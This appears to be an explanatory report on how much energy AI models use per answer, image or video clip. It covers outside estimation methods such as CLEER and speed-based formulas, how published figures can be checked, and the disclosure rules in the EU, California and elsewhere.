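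Serving software can also change how models rank on energy use. Chung and colleagues found that the 8-bit version of Qwen 3 Coder 480B used more energy than the 16-bit version at every batch size. A limitation in the serving software at the time caused this by forcing the 8-bit version to divide its work less evenly among the chips. A software update could reverse the result without any change to the model.

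Even a correct ranking of services by energy per clip may mislead people who compare them by energy per prompt. A service that makes four clips per prompt at 25 Wh each uses 100 Wh, more than a service that makes a single clip at 80 Wh.

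## Can anyone outside the company estimate or check the figure?

Outsiders can estimate how much energy a closed model uses by timing the service and guessing what hardware it runs on, or by measuring open models that perform similarly. For text, their estimates range from about 0.1 Wh to 40 Wh per answer. Neither method can confirm a company's own figure, because that requires records that only the company and its data centres hold.

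### Estimating from speed

A video clip that arrives after 60 seconds used about 12 Wh if one H100 worked on it at full power, but about 93 Wh if eight did. For text, the outsider also has to guess how many users share the chips. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimated the energy use of 30 language models by taking speeds from tests of public services and applying this formula:

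energy (Wh) = (wait for first token + output tokens ÷ tokens per second) × request's share of server power (W) × PUE ÷ 3,600

For large closed models, the team assumed that a server with eight chips handles eight requests at once, so each request accounts for an eighth of the server's power. Under the team's other assumptions, that is about 650 W, or 730 W with a PUE of 1.12. Each second of waiting for an answer therefore adds about 0.2 Wh. A 300-token answer from GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, came to 0.42 Wh, or about two seconds of waiting.

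The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the server handles eight requests at once. The team chose that number because short waiting times seemed consistent with batches of 4 to 16 requests. If the server handled 64 requests at the same speed, the estimate would fall to about 0.05 Wh, or somewhat more because busier chips draw more power. Chung and colleagues found that some models run most efficiently with hundreds of requests at once.

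Speed can also mislead outsiders who use it to estimate energy use. GPT-4o mini is smaller than GPT-4o but produced 60% fewer tokens per second on OpenAI's service. Jegham and colleagues concluded that it ran on older A100 chips and estimated that it used slightly more energy than GPT-4o for long prompts. But processing more requests at once would also slow each answer, while lowering the energy used per answer. The team's statistical test confirmed a difference between OpenAI's service and Microsoft's but could not identify the cause.

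Open models provide a test of the method because others have measured their energy use directly. For a 300-token answer from Llama 3.1 70B, the formula gave 1.10 Wh, about 14 times the 0.08 Wh that Caravaca measured. The equipment around the chips might explain a factor of two. Llama 3.3 70B has the same size and essentially the same design, so it needs nearly the same computation per token, but the formula gave 0.25 Wh, less than a quarter as much. Most of that difference probably comes from how the provider was running the two models when the testers timed them.

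The published error margins don't cover this problem. They reflect variation in measured speed and in how hard the chips work, while the number of chips and the batch size stay fixed.

### The 18 watt-hour estimate for GPT-5

The most widely repeated outside estimate is that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, uses an average of just over 18 Wh for a medium-length answer of 1,000 tokens. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 5 power consumption could be as much as eight times higher* attributes the estimate to the University of Rhode Island's AI lab, where Jegham works. The lab estimated that an answer of that length could use up to 40 Wh.

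Epoch AI estimates that a typical query to the older GPT-4o uses about 0.3 Wh. This is a tenth of the commonly cited 3 Wh because Epoch AI assumed newer hardware, a more efficient model and fewer tokens. Its estimate rises steeply when a user pastes in a long document.

| Estimate | Model and request | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | GPT-4o, typical query | About 0.3 |
| Epoch AI | GPT-4o, 10,000 tokens of input | 2.5 |
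| Epoch AI | GPT-4o, 100,000 tokens of input | Almost 40 |
| Jegham and colleagues | GPT-4.1 nano, 300-token answer | 0.10 |
| Jegham and colleagues | GPT-4o, 300-token answer | 0.42 |
| Jegham and colleagues | GPT-4o, 1,000-token answer | 1.21 |
| Jegham and colleagues | o3, a reasoning model, 1,000-token answer | 21.4 |
| Rhode Island AI lab | GPT-5, 1,000-token answer | Just over 18 |

The GPT-5 estimate is about 54 times Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query, but the two may not conflict. By the Rhode Island method, GPT-4o uses 2.9 times as much energy for 1,000 tokens as for 300, and o3 uses nearly 18 times as much as GPT-4o at the same length. Multiplying 0.34 Wh by both factors gives about 17 Wh, close to the GPT-5 estimate. Altman also gave his figure two months before GPT-5 came out, for the mix of short and long questions people were asking then.

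Direct measurements support the claim that reasoning has a large effect on energy use. Chung and colleagues found a 25-fold difference, and the AI Energy Score tests showed a 30-fold one. The absolute figure is more doubtful, because the assumed batch size could easily make it several times too high. About 18 Wh is believable for a long reasoning answer but is a poor estimate for an ordinary question.

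The headline comparison with GPT-4 is weaker still, because the result depends on the baseline. GPT-5 uses about nine times as much energy as the 2.12 Wh that Tom's Hardware gives for GPT-4. The 2025 paper gives 6.5 Wh for the original GPT-4 and 1.21 Wh for GPT-4o at the same length, which would make the multiple about three or fifteen, respectively.

### Measuring similar open models

The alternative is to measure the energy use of an open model that resembles the closed one. OpenAI released two possible stand-ins in 2025, the open models GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. Hugging Face tested them on a server with eight A100 chips and measured 0.49 and 1.84 Wh, respectively, for answers of only 25 tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4 used 4.03 Wh in the same test, although it has about an eighth as many weights as the larger OpenAI model. An outsider who chose a stand-in by size alone could therefore get a misleading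 estimate.

Testing a stand-in model is useful only if it is run the way a commercial operator would run it, so the set-up matters as much as the choice of model. If energy rose in proportion to length, the larger OpenAI model in this test would need about 22 Wh for 300 tokens, far more than anyone estimates for a busy service.

Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, built a four-step method around that requirement. It released the method, CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), on September 29, 2026.

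The first method is testing. Sustainable AI Group ran more than 20 open models with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion weights. Across more than 2,400 runs and 425 million tokens, it varied the chips, the batch size, the serving software and how the model was divided among chips. The results show how energy use and speed change together.

The second step, mapping, matches each closed model to the open models whose observed performance is closest. The third step, projection, uses the power curves measured for those open models to estimate the closed model's energy per token. According to Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, the results also include the energy used by host servers, idle capacity and cooling.

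The final step produces a distribution of possible values, because a single value would be misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that a closed model writes 60 tokens a second and that the open models standing in for it reach that speed using 0.3 to 0.9 joules per token, depending on batch size. A 500-token answer would then take between 0.04 and 0.13 Wh, and the user could see nothing that would narrow that range.

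CLEER improves on the Rhode Island method by measuring many set-ups instead of assuming one. It still assumes that the closed model behaves like the models measured in its place. The best test would be to treat an open model as if it were closed, estimate its energy use from speed alone, and compare the estimate with a meter reading. Without such a test for each type of model, even a wide range of estimates can miss the true value.

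CLEER's current release, CLEER-Text-0926, covers text but not images or video. It estimates energy per token for chat and for agents, which carry out tasks such as programming over many steps. The main outside source for commercial video is still *Lights, Camera, Carbon*.

These sources are also less independent of one another than they look. Boris Gamazaychikov, head of Sustainable AI Group, and his colleague Sasha Luccioni co-wrote the video estimates and lead the AI Energy Score. Carbon Trust lists both in the expert group that advised on its video report. Agreement among these projects is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

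### What CLEER found

The estimated energy for the same task varied more than 30-fold between models. The large models that companies sell as their most capable, such as Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol, used nearly four times as much on average as lighter ones such as Haiku and Terra. Sustainable AI Group found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use.

The comparison uses the same number of tokens for every model, so it leaves out differences in answer length. If one model uses 30 times as much energy per token as another and also writes answers three times as long, it uses 90 times as much energy per answer.

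The amount of work in a session had a similarly large effect. With the same model, a typical agentic session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy agentic session used more than 100 times as much. A programmer who runs agents all day can therefore learn very little about their own energy use from a company's figure for a typical chat answer.

The dashboard's default settings can raise the totals. It assumes a PUE of 1.45, which gives a third more electricity use than Google's average of 1.09 would. Its carbon estimate assumes on-site gas generators that emit 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, well above the American average of 410. Users can change both settings.

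### Why CLEER cannot check Google

Google runs Gemini on its own TPUs, and Sustainable AI Group found no accessible tool that measures their energy use directly, so it could not test open models on the same hardware. Instead, it started from Google's published figure for accelerator energy and adjusted it for each Gemini model's observed performance, the published power of the chips and assumptions about how Google uses them. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with many random values for the uncertain inputs, to produce its range of estimates.

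The Gemini estimates are based largely on Google's own figure, so comparing the two does little to check it. If Google's figure is too low by half, the estimates will tend to be too low as well.

The group intends to replace its estimates when a developer publishes trustworthy measurements. In Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), Gamazaychikov invited developers who think the results are wrong to prove it "with some actual data".

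### What a price can reveal

Price is the only figure that every commercial service publishes, and it gives some indication of energy use. In about one in five comparisons between two models, CLEER estimated that the cheaper model used more energy. Choosing by price is therefore better than choosing at random, which would be wrong about half the time, but it would still often lead a buyer to the more energy-intensive model. These energy figures are estimates, because nobody outside the companies has metered the closed models.

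The price of a clip can also set a rough upper limit on the energy used to make it. The comparison by Coignion and colleagues implies that renting an H100 costs at least about $2 an hour. At that rate, a seller that charges $0.07 for a clip could pay for about 126 seconds of one chip, or 25 Wh of GPU energy, before losing money. For a clip that costs $1.50, the limit is about 525 Wh, which is too high to rule out much.

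Even the lower limit assumes that the seller pays rental prices and wants to cover its costs. A company that owns its chips may pay less per hour, and one trying to win customers may sell at a loss. Free services have no price on which to base an estimate.

### Testing whether a claim is plausible

The easiest way to check a company's published figure is to see whether it fits other known facts. Dividing the energy by latency, as described earlier for LTX-Video, can reveal an impossible power draw, and multiplying it by the number of outputs can reveal an impossible total energy use.

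The second check casts doubt on the 18 Wh estimate. Tom's Hardware multiplied the estimate by ChatGPT's reported 2.5 billion requests a day and got 45 gigawatt-hours a day, a constant draw of about 1.9 gigawatts. Answering users took less than a third of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024. If electricity followed the same split, the whole company would need over 6 gigawatts, or about 55 terawatt-hours a year, nearly a third of what all American data centres used in 2023. The split may have changed since, but 18 Wh looks much too high as an average for every request.

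The same test provides almost no evidence against a low figure. The requests would take 0.85 gigawatt-hours a day at 0.34 Wh each and 1.7 gigawatt-hours at 0.68 Wh, and neither total is obviously impossible.

Epoch AI published its estimate of 0.3 Wh before Altman gave 0.34 Wh, and the closeness of the two figures is also weak evidence for both. OpenAI's help page is not further evidence, because it only cites Epoch AI.

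### Comparing the claim with an electricity meter

Reconciliation means multiplying the number of outputs a company generates by its reported mean energy per output, then comparing the result with metered electricity. Suppose a video service reports 50 million clips in three months at a mean of 40 Wh each, including cooling, for a total of 2 gigawatt-hours. If the meters for the machines that run the service record 3.4 gigawatt-hours, then 1.4 gigawatt-hours are unaccounted for, or 28 Wh per clip.

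The gap could come from rejected clips, idle machines or a second service on the same hardware, so it does not prove that the company lied. It could also come from the choice of statistic. If 40 Wh is the median and the mean is 68 Wh, the two totals match exactly. Even so, the check means the company has to explain the difference.

Checking the figure against metered electricity works only if the meter covers little besides the service. At 0.34 Wh each, 2.5 billion requests a day use about 310 gigawatt-hours a year, while a one-gigawatt campus at full power uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours. Doubling the energy per request would add only 3.5% to the campus total, and a modest change in training could hide that. A false count of outputs could also cancel a false energy figure, so the auditor has to check the count separately.

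More data-centre totals may soon be available. OpenAI pledged in November 2026 to publish the water and power use of its American data centres, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs*. It has also promised a yearly public report that includes energy use for a project in Pike County, Ohio. Outsiders could use these totals to check a per-output figure if OpenAI also separates the energy used for training from that used for inference and publishes the number of outputs.

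California now requires emissions reports from its largest AI companies, according to Marketplace's *California wants receipts on AI’s impact on climate change* (2026). These reports are a looser check because an outsider would first have to convert emissions back into electricity use, and a company's purchases of clean power can make that conversion unreliable.

No major developer appears to have published a full reconciliation for an AI service.

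### Supervised tests and audits

A supervised benchmark run would let a neutral tester measure a closed model while the model stays with its developer. AI Energy Score's current process for closed models is unsupervised and relies on developers to report their results honestly. Under its *Submission Portal* rules, the project may publish the energy results but promises to keep the developer's configuration private.

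A developer could submit a smaller or faster version of its model for testing, and the logs might still look normal. A tester on site could check for this by choosing the prompts on the day, attaching a separate power meter and comparing the outputs with those of the public service. For images and video, this comparison could be quite precise if the service lets users fix the random starting noise, because the same model should then produce nearly the same picture.

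Supervisors would catch false logs and substituted models, but they would not learn how many requests the real service handles at once or how many machines sit idle. The developer could also replace the model the following week.

An audit can cover the live service, because the auditor works from the company's records of requests, machines and power. It is the best way to find equipment that the company didn't count or prompts that it left out of its average. Its value depends on how much the auditor is allowed to see and whether there is an agreed definition to audit against. The company usually pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

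Mistral's life-cycle study, which two consultancies reviewed, is the clearest public case of an outside check. But readers don't have the underlying electricity data, so they cannot repeat the calculation and have to trust the reviewers.

Checks are much easier when a service runs an open model and publishes its method. Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) describes how the Swedish provider calculates carbon emissions for each customer's request. For Kimi K3, an open model, Berget AI puts the emissions of an ordinary request at roughly 0.4 grams of carbon dioxide in Sweden, against 3.2 grams on the same hardware in Texas. If the Texan grid is close to the American average, 3.2 grams corresponds to roughly 8 Wh. Anyone with suitable chips could run the same model to check whether that is reasonable, although only Berget AI knows how busy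 its machines are.

Regulators could check more than any of these outsiders if the law lets them require companies to hand over records and allow inspections of their machines. They could then compare the request logs, the power data and the published figure for the same day. The public might still learn little from these checks. Ebert and colleagues point out that the energy information required by the EU's AI Act goes to authorities bound by confidentiality, so researchers cannot use it to check what a company has published.

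## What does the law require now?

No law in force appears to make companies publish how much energy a model uses per image, video or answer. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Since August 2025 it has required developers of large models to record energy consumption, but only the authorities can see these records. Rules elsewhere apply to data centres or whole companies.

### What the AI Act requires on energy

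Article 53 of the Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for large models usable for many tasks. A provider, usually the developer, has to write technical documentation for each model and keep it up to date. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". If the provider doesn't know the consumption, "the energy consumption may be based on information about computational resources used".

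In practice, this fallback means multiplying chip-hours by power. For example, training a model on 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days takes 720,000 chip-hours, which at 700 W per chip is about 504 megawatt-hours. Counting the rest of the servers, idle machines and cooling, in the proportion that Google reports for Gemini, would raise the total to about 860 megawatt-hours. Either number would seem to satisfy the annex, which does not say which of these uses of energy to count.

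The Act lets the Commission settle such questions later through a delegated act, a regulation that the Commission adopts itself under powers the Act gives it. The stated aim is "comparable and verifiable documentation". In spring 2026, the Commission was still asking companies how to measure AI's energy use.

The Act treats high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, differently. Ebert and colleagues point out that the documentation for these systems has to cover computing resources but not energy. They also find it unclear how the two sets of rules overlap when a high-risk system contains a general-purpose model.

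The short energy provision is what remained after long negotiations. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a legal analysis, traces the Act's climate aims mainly to the European Parliament's position of June 2023. Later drafts weakened them, particularly on inference. Euronews (2024) quoted Irina Orssich, a Commission official responsible for AI policy, as saying that the negotiators had discussed AI's energy use but "it was hardly possible to measure it". She said the Commission was looking for benchmarks. That explanation is less convincing today for open models, whose energy use several research groups have measured. It is still partly convincing for live services, where researchers disagree about what to count.

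### Does the duty cover inference?

The Act requires a figure for the energy consumption "of the model" but does not mention inference. Ebert and colleagues read the duty as covering training. They point out that the same paragraph in Annex XI introduces its list as information about the model's "process for the development", which does not include answering users' requests.

The wording also allows a broader reading. The item before the energy requirement covers computing resources "used to train the model", but the energy item has no such limit. If the legislators had wanted only training energy, they could have repeated the phrase. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) summarises the law as requiring figures for both training and operations. This is a journalist's summary, not a legal ruling, but it shows that not everyone reads the law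 narrowly.

The narrow reading fits the text better, because the item appears in a list about development. A court could still decide otherwise, but even then providers might not have to calculate a per-output figure, because "energy consumption of the model" could just as well mean a yearly total. A new model also has no record of use at launch, so the provider could only report a test result and update it later.

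### Which image and video models fall under the duty

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition seems to extend beyond chatbots, since the Act's introductory recitals give large generative models as a typical example and mention images and video among their outputs.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a rough numerical test. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, and a model above the threshold can fall outside the category if it does only one narrow task.

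The threshold of 10²³ operations is low for a commercial video model. An H100 running at 40% of its theoretical speed would reach it in about 70,000 hours and use about 49 megawatt-hours. At 100 Wh per clip, a service would use that much electricity after 490,000 clips. At that rate, the 40 million Veo 3 videos mentioned earlier would use as much electricity as a training run 80 times as large as the threshold. A record of training energy alone can therefore leave out most of the electricity a popular video model uses.

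Many of the models researchers have measured are probably exempt from the documentation duty. The Act exempts providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Alibaba's WAN2.1, released under an open licence, is a likely candidate for the exemption.

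Exempting open models makes some sense, because anyone with a suitable chip can measure how much energy such a model uses to make a clip. But outsiders cannot measure the energy used in training after the fact, so for an exempt model that figure may remain unknown, even to the authorities, unless the developer publishes it.

The duty also applies only to the model's provider, so a company that sells access to another developer's video model does not have to document that model's energy use. The provider does not have to share this information with the company either, because Annex XII does not include energy in what providers must tell companies that build products on their models.

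### Who can read the documents, and since when

Providers keep their documentation ready and hand it over only "upon request" to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, and to national authorities. Both must keep it confidential.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Providers that had a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

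In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would mainly postpone obligations for high-risk systems and would leave the energy item in Annex XI unchanged.

An authority could still compare a provider's confidential records with its public statements, or use several providers' records to design a measurement standard. But the records don't directly help a customer choose between two image generators, because neither company has to make them public.

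### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out guidelines that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form with fields for energy. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, recommends the form in *Energy and resource efficiency* as a way to document energy consumption.

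On the form, providers report the energy used for training and the computation used for inference, meaning the number of operations the model needs for a task the provider describes. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, lists the inference field as energy consumption, but Ebert and colleagues describe it as compute, which matches the form.

For video, the amount of computation is a reasonable guide to energy use. If the H100 in the WAN2.1 example ran at 30% of its theoretical speed instead of 45.6% and drew the same power, the default clip would use 120 Wh instead of 79 Wh. An authority that knew only the number of operations would get the right order of magnitude for energy use and could rank models of similar design fairly well.

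For text, the authority can learn much less about energy use from the number of operations, because that number does not reflect the savings from batching. Two providers could enter the same number on the form even if one used five times as much electricity as the other.

The legal basis for the inference field is also weak. Ebert and colleagues note that the drafters relied on the paragraph of Annex XI about the development process. Most major AI companies have signed the Code, but signing is voluntary, and a provider can leave at any time and show compliance in another way. A company would have a reason to leave if it thought the inference field went beyond the Act. In 2025, xAI, which runs the video generator Grok Imagine, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

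The most disputed part of the form is an exemption. According to the Green Software Foundation, a provider doesn't have to disclose its energy use if it lacks "critical information from compute or hardware provider". The exemption could apply to many developers, because they often rent their chips from a cloud company and don't have its electricity meter readings.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

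Within weeks, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislature, called the exemption a major loophole. He urged the Commission to fix it when assessing whether the Code was adequate (Bertuzzi, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*, 29 July 2025).

The Commission did not amend the Code. It replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Lagodinsky then complained to the Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. Lagodinsky argued that the exemption violates the binding text of the Act and makes the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*,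 30 October 2025).

Lagodinsky's reading of the text is the stronger one. Annex XI allows a company that does not know its energy consumption to estimate it from computing resources. A developer that rents chips normally knows how many it rented and for how long, because the cloud company bills it for them. Multiplying the total chip-hours by the chip's rated power gives at least a rough number. The Code therefore excuses companies in a situation where the Act allows an estimate instead.

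Under the annex, the figure "may" come from computing resources, so a defender of the Code could argue that an estimate is permitted but not clearly required. Such estimates can also be poor, because chips often draw less than their rated power during inference. The error should usually be smaller for training, which keeps chips busier than most text services do, and an authority could ask the provider to state its method.

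The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry (case 3162/2025/MIK) on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. She asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy reporting and to explain why it believed it could not assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked for a meeting by 20 March.

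She also asked about the Code's legal status. The Commission can approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Lagodinsky had suggested this so that the rules would apply uniformly. Approval would help his cause only if the Commission corrected the exemption first. Otherwise, it would strengthen the exemption along with the rest of the Code.

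Anjinho closed the case in October. *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (European Ombudsman, 8 October 2026) describes the outcome as encouragement to the Commission. This puts some public pressure on the Commission but does not bind it, because the Ombudsman cannot annul or rewrite EU measures. Closing the case did not by itself remove the exemption, and a provider that lacks data from its cloud company can still cite the Code.

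### The Commission's study and a possible AI label

While the inquiry was open, the Commission began work on measuring AI's energy use. It ran a consultation from 7 April to 15 May 2026 as part of a study it had commissioned on energy-efficient and low-emission AI. Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU* lists the intended respondents as AI developers and deployers of every size and their suppliers of components and services.

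The consultation's questions went further than the wording of Annex XI. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, they covered both training and inference, and whether companies could get the data they would need. The Commission said a full picture requires information on computing resources, electricity consumption and hardware. It also asked which performance indicators would suit AI.

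The Code's exemption is meant to address the same problem of access to data. If most respondents say that cloud companies won't share electricity data, the Commission could conclude that the exemption is necessary, or that cloud companies need a reporting duty. The public may not learn much about individual companies' positions, because respondents answered anonymously. The AI Office has promised a summary based on aggregated data and will not quote anyone directly.

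The Commission intends to use the study to develop a measurement framework for the Act's energy aims and a "potential" energy and emissions label for AI. The framework could become the basis of the delegated act on methods. In the announcements, the Commission does not commit to introducing the label or say whether it would apply to models, services or single outputs.

The Act also gives the Commission until 2 August 2028 to report on progress towards standards for developing general-purpose models energy-efficiently and to assess whether binding measures are needed. This review too concerns development, so it would not have to cover the energy used per clip.

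### The label for data centres

The EU is further ahead with a label for buildings. The 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to report sustainability indicators to a central database. About 49 fully loaded servers with eight H100s each draw that much power, so any large video service in the EU would run in data centres above the threshold.

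On 21 September 2026, the Commission presented a common rating scheme for these data centres. The scheme should make the energy and water use of sites in the same region easier to compare, and encourage operators to use renewable power and pass on waste heat, according to the Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The first labels are expected in 2027.

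The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) is a delegated act, so it can take effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council of member states objects. They normally have two months to do so, which means the period ends in late November 2026 at the earliest. Either can extend it by two more months, into January 2027.

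The Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards. Its consultation on them runs until 14 December 2026, and it plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027, well before the supporting 24-month study, which began in early 2026, ends. Euronews' *EU moves to curb energy and water for data centres* (2026) also reports that the September rules monitor consumption and that minimum requirements come later.

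The rating scheme will give customers information about a data centre as a whole, but not about the models running in it. The AI Act does cover models, but it gives customers no information about their energy use. A developer that offers a video model in the EU falls under the Act wherever its chips are, whereas the rating scheme covers only data centres in the EU. If a user in Paris requests a clip and a data centre in Texas generates it, the European label will not cover the electricity used.

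Even the building data in the EU database are public only as aggregate numbers, as Ebert and colleagues explain. In September 2026, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports challenged this secrecy with a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on public access to environmental information (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*). If the complaint succeeds, researchers might obtain the electricity totals of individual sites.

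The EU is weakening its company-wide reporting rules. In December 2025, the European Parliament agreed to cut the scope and obligations of two directives on corporate sustainability. One of them, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, requires large companies to publish data on their environmental impact.

### California's emissions reports

California has gone further than any other American state in making AI companies report their climate impact, though its law, Senate Bill 253, is general and does not mention AI. It applies to publicly traded and private companies that operate in the state and have at least $1 billion in revenue. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) reports that the law covers about 2,500 companies, including the big AI companies.

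The first reports were due in the second week of November 2026. They have to cover a company's own greenhouse gas emissions and those from producing the power it uses. Hours before the deadline, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court upheld this requirement, but it ruled against a further set of reports on supply chain emissions, due in 2027. The state could still appeal to the Supreme Court.

The ruling matters more for AI companies than for most others because many of them rent their computing. In the usual accounting system, electricity a company buys counts as its own energy use, while electricity a supplier uses on its behalf counts as part of its supply chain. If a developer runs its models in another company's data centre, most of the emissions from its clips and answers could therefore fall into the part the court struck down. The split depends on the rental contract and on whether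 the developer treats the machines as under its control.

A low total in a developer's first report would therefore be weak evidence that its models use little energy. The models' emissions might appear in the cloud company's report, mixed with those of its other customers. Eric Masanet, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who studies data centres, told Marketplace that "there's no line item for AI" in most or any of the technology industry's environmental reports.

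Even complete reports would not let researchers compare models, because a company's total combines training, inference, offices and travel.

### The rest of the United States

Other states have also passed laws on data centres and on AI transparency, but Ebert and colleagues found none that requires energy data for individual models. California's AB 2013, for example, has required developers since January 2026 to post a summary of their training data, including its sources and volume, but it does not require them to state the energy or computing they used.

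Federal policy has moved away from disclosure. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises what listed companies tell investors, stopped enforcing its climate disclosure rules. President Trump also issued an executive order seeking to override state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. A state that tried to require energy figures for each AI output might therefore face a legal challenge before it collected any.

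### China, Japan and South Korea

China regulates how efficiently data centres run but does not require them or AI developers to publish their energy use. In 2021 the government launched a plan to move energy-intensive data centres to western regions with more resources, and in July 2024 it issued an action plan for low-carbon data centres. Ebert and colleagues describe China's environmental ambition as growing, though it has no specific transparency requirements for data centres or AI. Chinese companies develop several of the leading video models, including Seedance and WAN2.1, so the lack of a domestic disclosure requirement leaves a large part of the market uncovered.

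Japan's Energy Conservation Act, as revised in 2022, requires companies that use more than a set amount of energy, including data-centre operators, to disclose their consumption, efficiency measures and plans for improvement. The government wants data centres to reach a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.4 by 2030, a level that the top 15% already met in 2020, and it can fine companies that don't comply.

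The Japanese target makes only a small difference to the energy used per image or clip. A data centre that improved its PUE from 1.5 to 1.4 would use about 7% less electricity for the same computing. Halving the number of denoising steps would save nearly half the energy per clip but leave the PUE unchanged.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers matters such as labelling AI-generated content and managing the risks of very large models. It does not appear to require energy figures for individual outputs. Ebert and colleagues do not include South Korea in their comparison of countries.

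### Is there still no public duty on inference energy?

In February 2026, Ebert and colleagues concluded that no jurisdiction they examined required companies to publish the energy used for inference. Besides the places already discussed, they covered Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil, the United Kingdom, Canada and India. The table compares the main rules at the end of the year.

| Rule | What a company reports on | Separate inference energy for each model? | Public? |
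|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Each general-purpose model | Disputed | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Each general-purpose model | Computation only | No |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Each data centre of at least 500 kW | No | Aggregates; site labels planned |
| California's Senate Bill 253 | Emissions of the whole company | No | Yes |
| Japan's Energy Conservation Act | Large energy users | No | Some disclosure of energy use and plans |
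| China's data-centre standards | Efficiency of data centres | No | No |

Nothing newer contradicts the finding. The European consultation in spring 2026 was about how to measure inference energy, and the label it mentioned is still only a possibility. The September rating scheme applies to buildings, and California's November reports apply to companies. A smaller country outside the comparison could have passed a law that few people noticed. If so, the major developers must have ignored it so far, since none of them seems to have published the energy used per image or video.

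The Commission could close part of the gap without a new law. Article 53 allows it to update Annexes XI and XII through delegated acts as technology develops. It could try to use that power to name inference explicitly, or to add energy use to the information providers give to companies building on their models. Making the figures public would be harder, because the confidentiality rules are in the Act itself and only Parliament and the Council can change them.

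## What disclosure duties have been proposed, and what are the objections?

Disclosure proposals range from voluntary scores to a mandatory label on the page where a user types a prompt. Few cover the energy used per output. The American bills mostly cover totals for whole data centres, and industry groups have opposed even those.

### Appeals and contract clauses

The least demanding proposals are voluntary. Developers can already submit their models to the AI Energy Score, though closed-model developers have not done so. In June 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on large AI developers to "publicly disclose the full environmental impact" of their systems, according to the United Nations' *LONDON / GUTERRES CLIMATE AND ENERGY*.

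The UN appeal covers carbon, water and land footprints and asks companies to run all their data centres on renewable energy by 2030, according to UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026). It aims to make companies comparable, but the announcement doesn't mention figures per image, clip or answer. A company could respond with yearly totals for carbon, water and land without disclosing its energy use. PYMNTS's *UN Pushes for Greater Transparency on AI’s Environmental Footprint* (2026) reports that participation is voluntary.

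Customers have more leverage because they can refuse to buy. In April 2025, Sasha Luccioni, then at Hugging Face, published a sample tender question for companies that buy AI services. Buyers would ask sellers for an AI Energy Score or an equivalent rating. Sellers without one would have to estimate the kilowatt-hours used for "typical workloads" and the carbon emitted per inference or training session.

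The sample contract clause is stricter. A supplier without a score must disclose "power usage and carbon emissions per AI processing unit (e.g. query)". It must also tell the buyer about changes that materially affect efficiency and provide updated scores on request. The buyer may treat a failure to disclose as a breach of contract and impose penalties.

The clause is one of the few proposals that would produce a figure for a single output, and it needs no new law. The wording is too loose for video because "typical workloads" lets the seller choose the clip, and the seller would report power instead of energy. A careful buyer would ask for watt-hours and specify the clip's length and resolution. Only a large customer can negotiate such terms, and the public would see the figure only if the buyer or seller published it.

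### Reports to a regulator

In March 2026, U.S. Senator Dick Durbin introduced the *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (S. 4213). For every data centre with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts, operators would report energy and water use month by month, power usage effectiveness (PUE), and projections for five years. The reports would go to the state, or to federal agencies where a state has no programme. The public would get regional totals, excluding information the agencies considered proprietary. In August, Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, still listed the bill as in committee.

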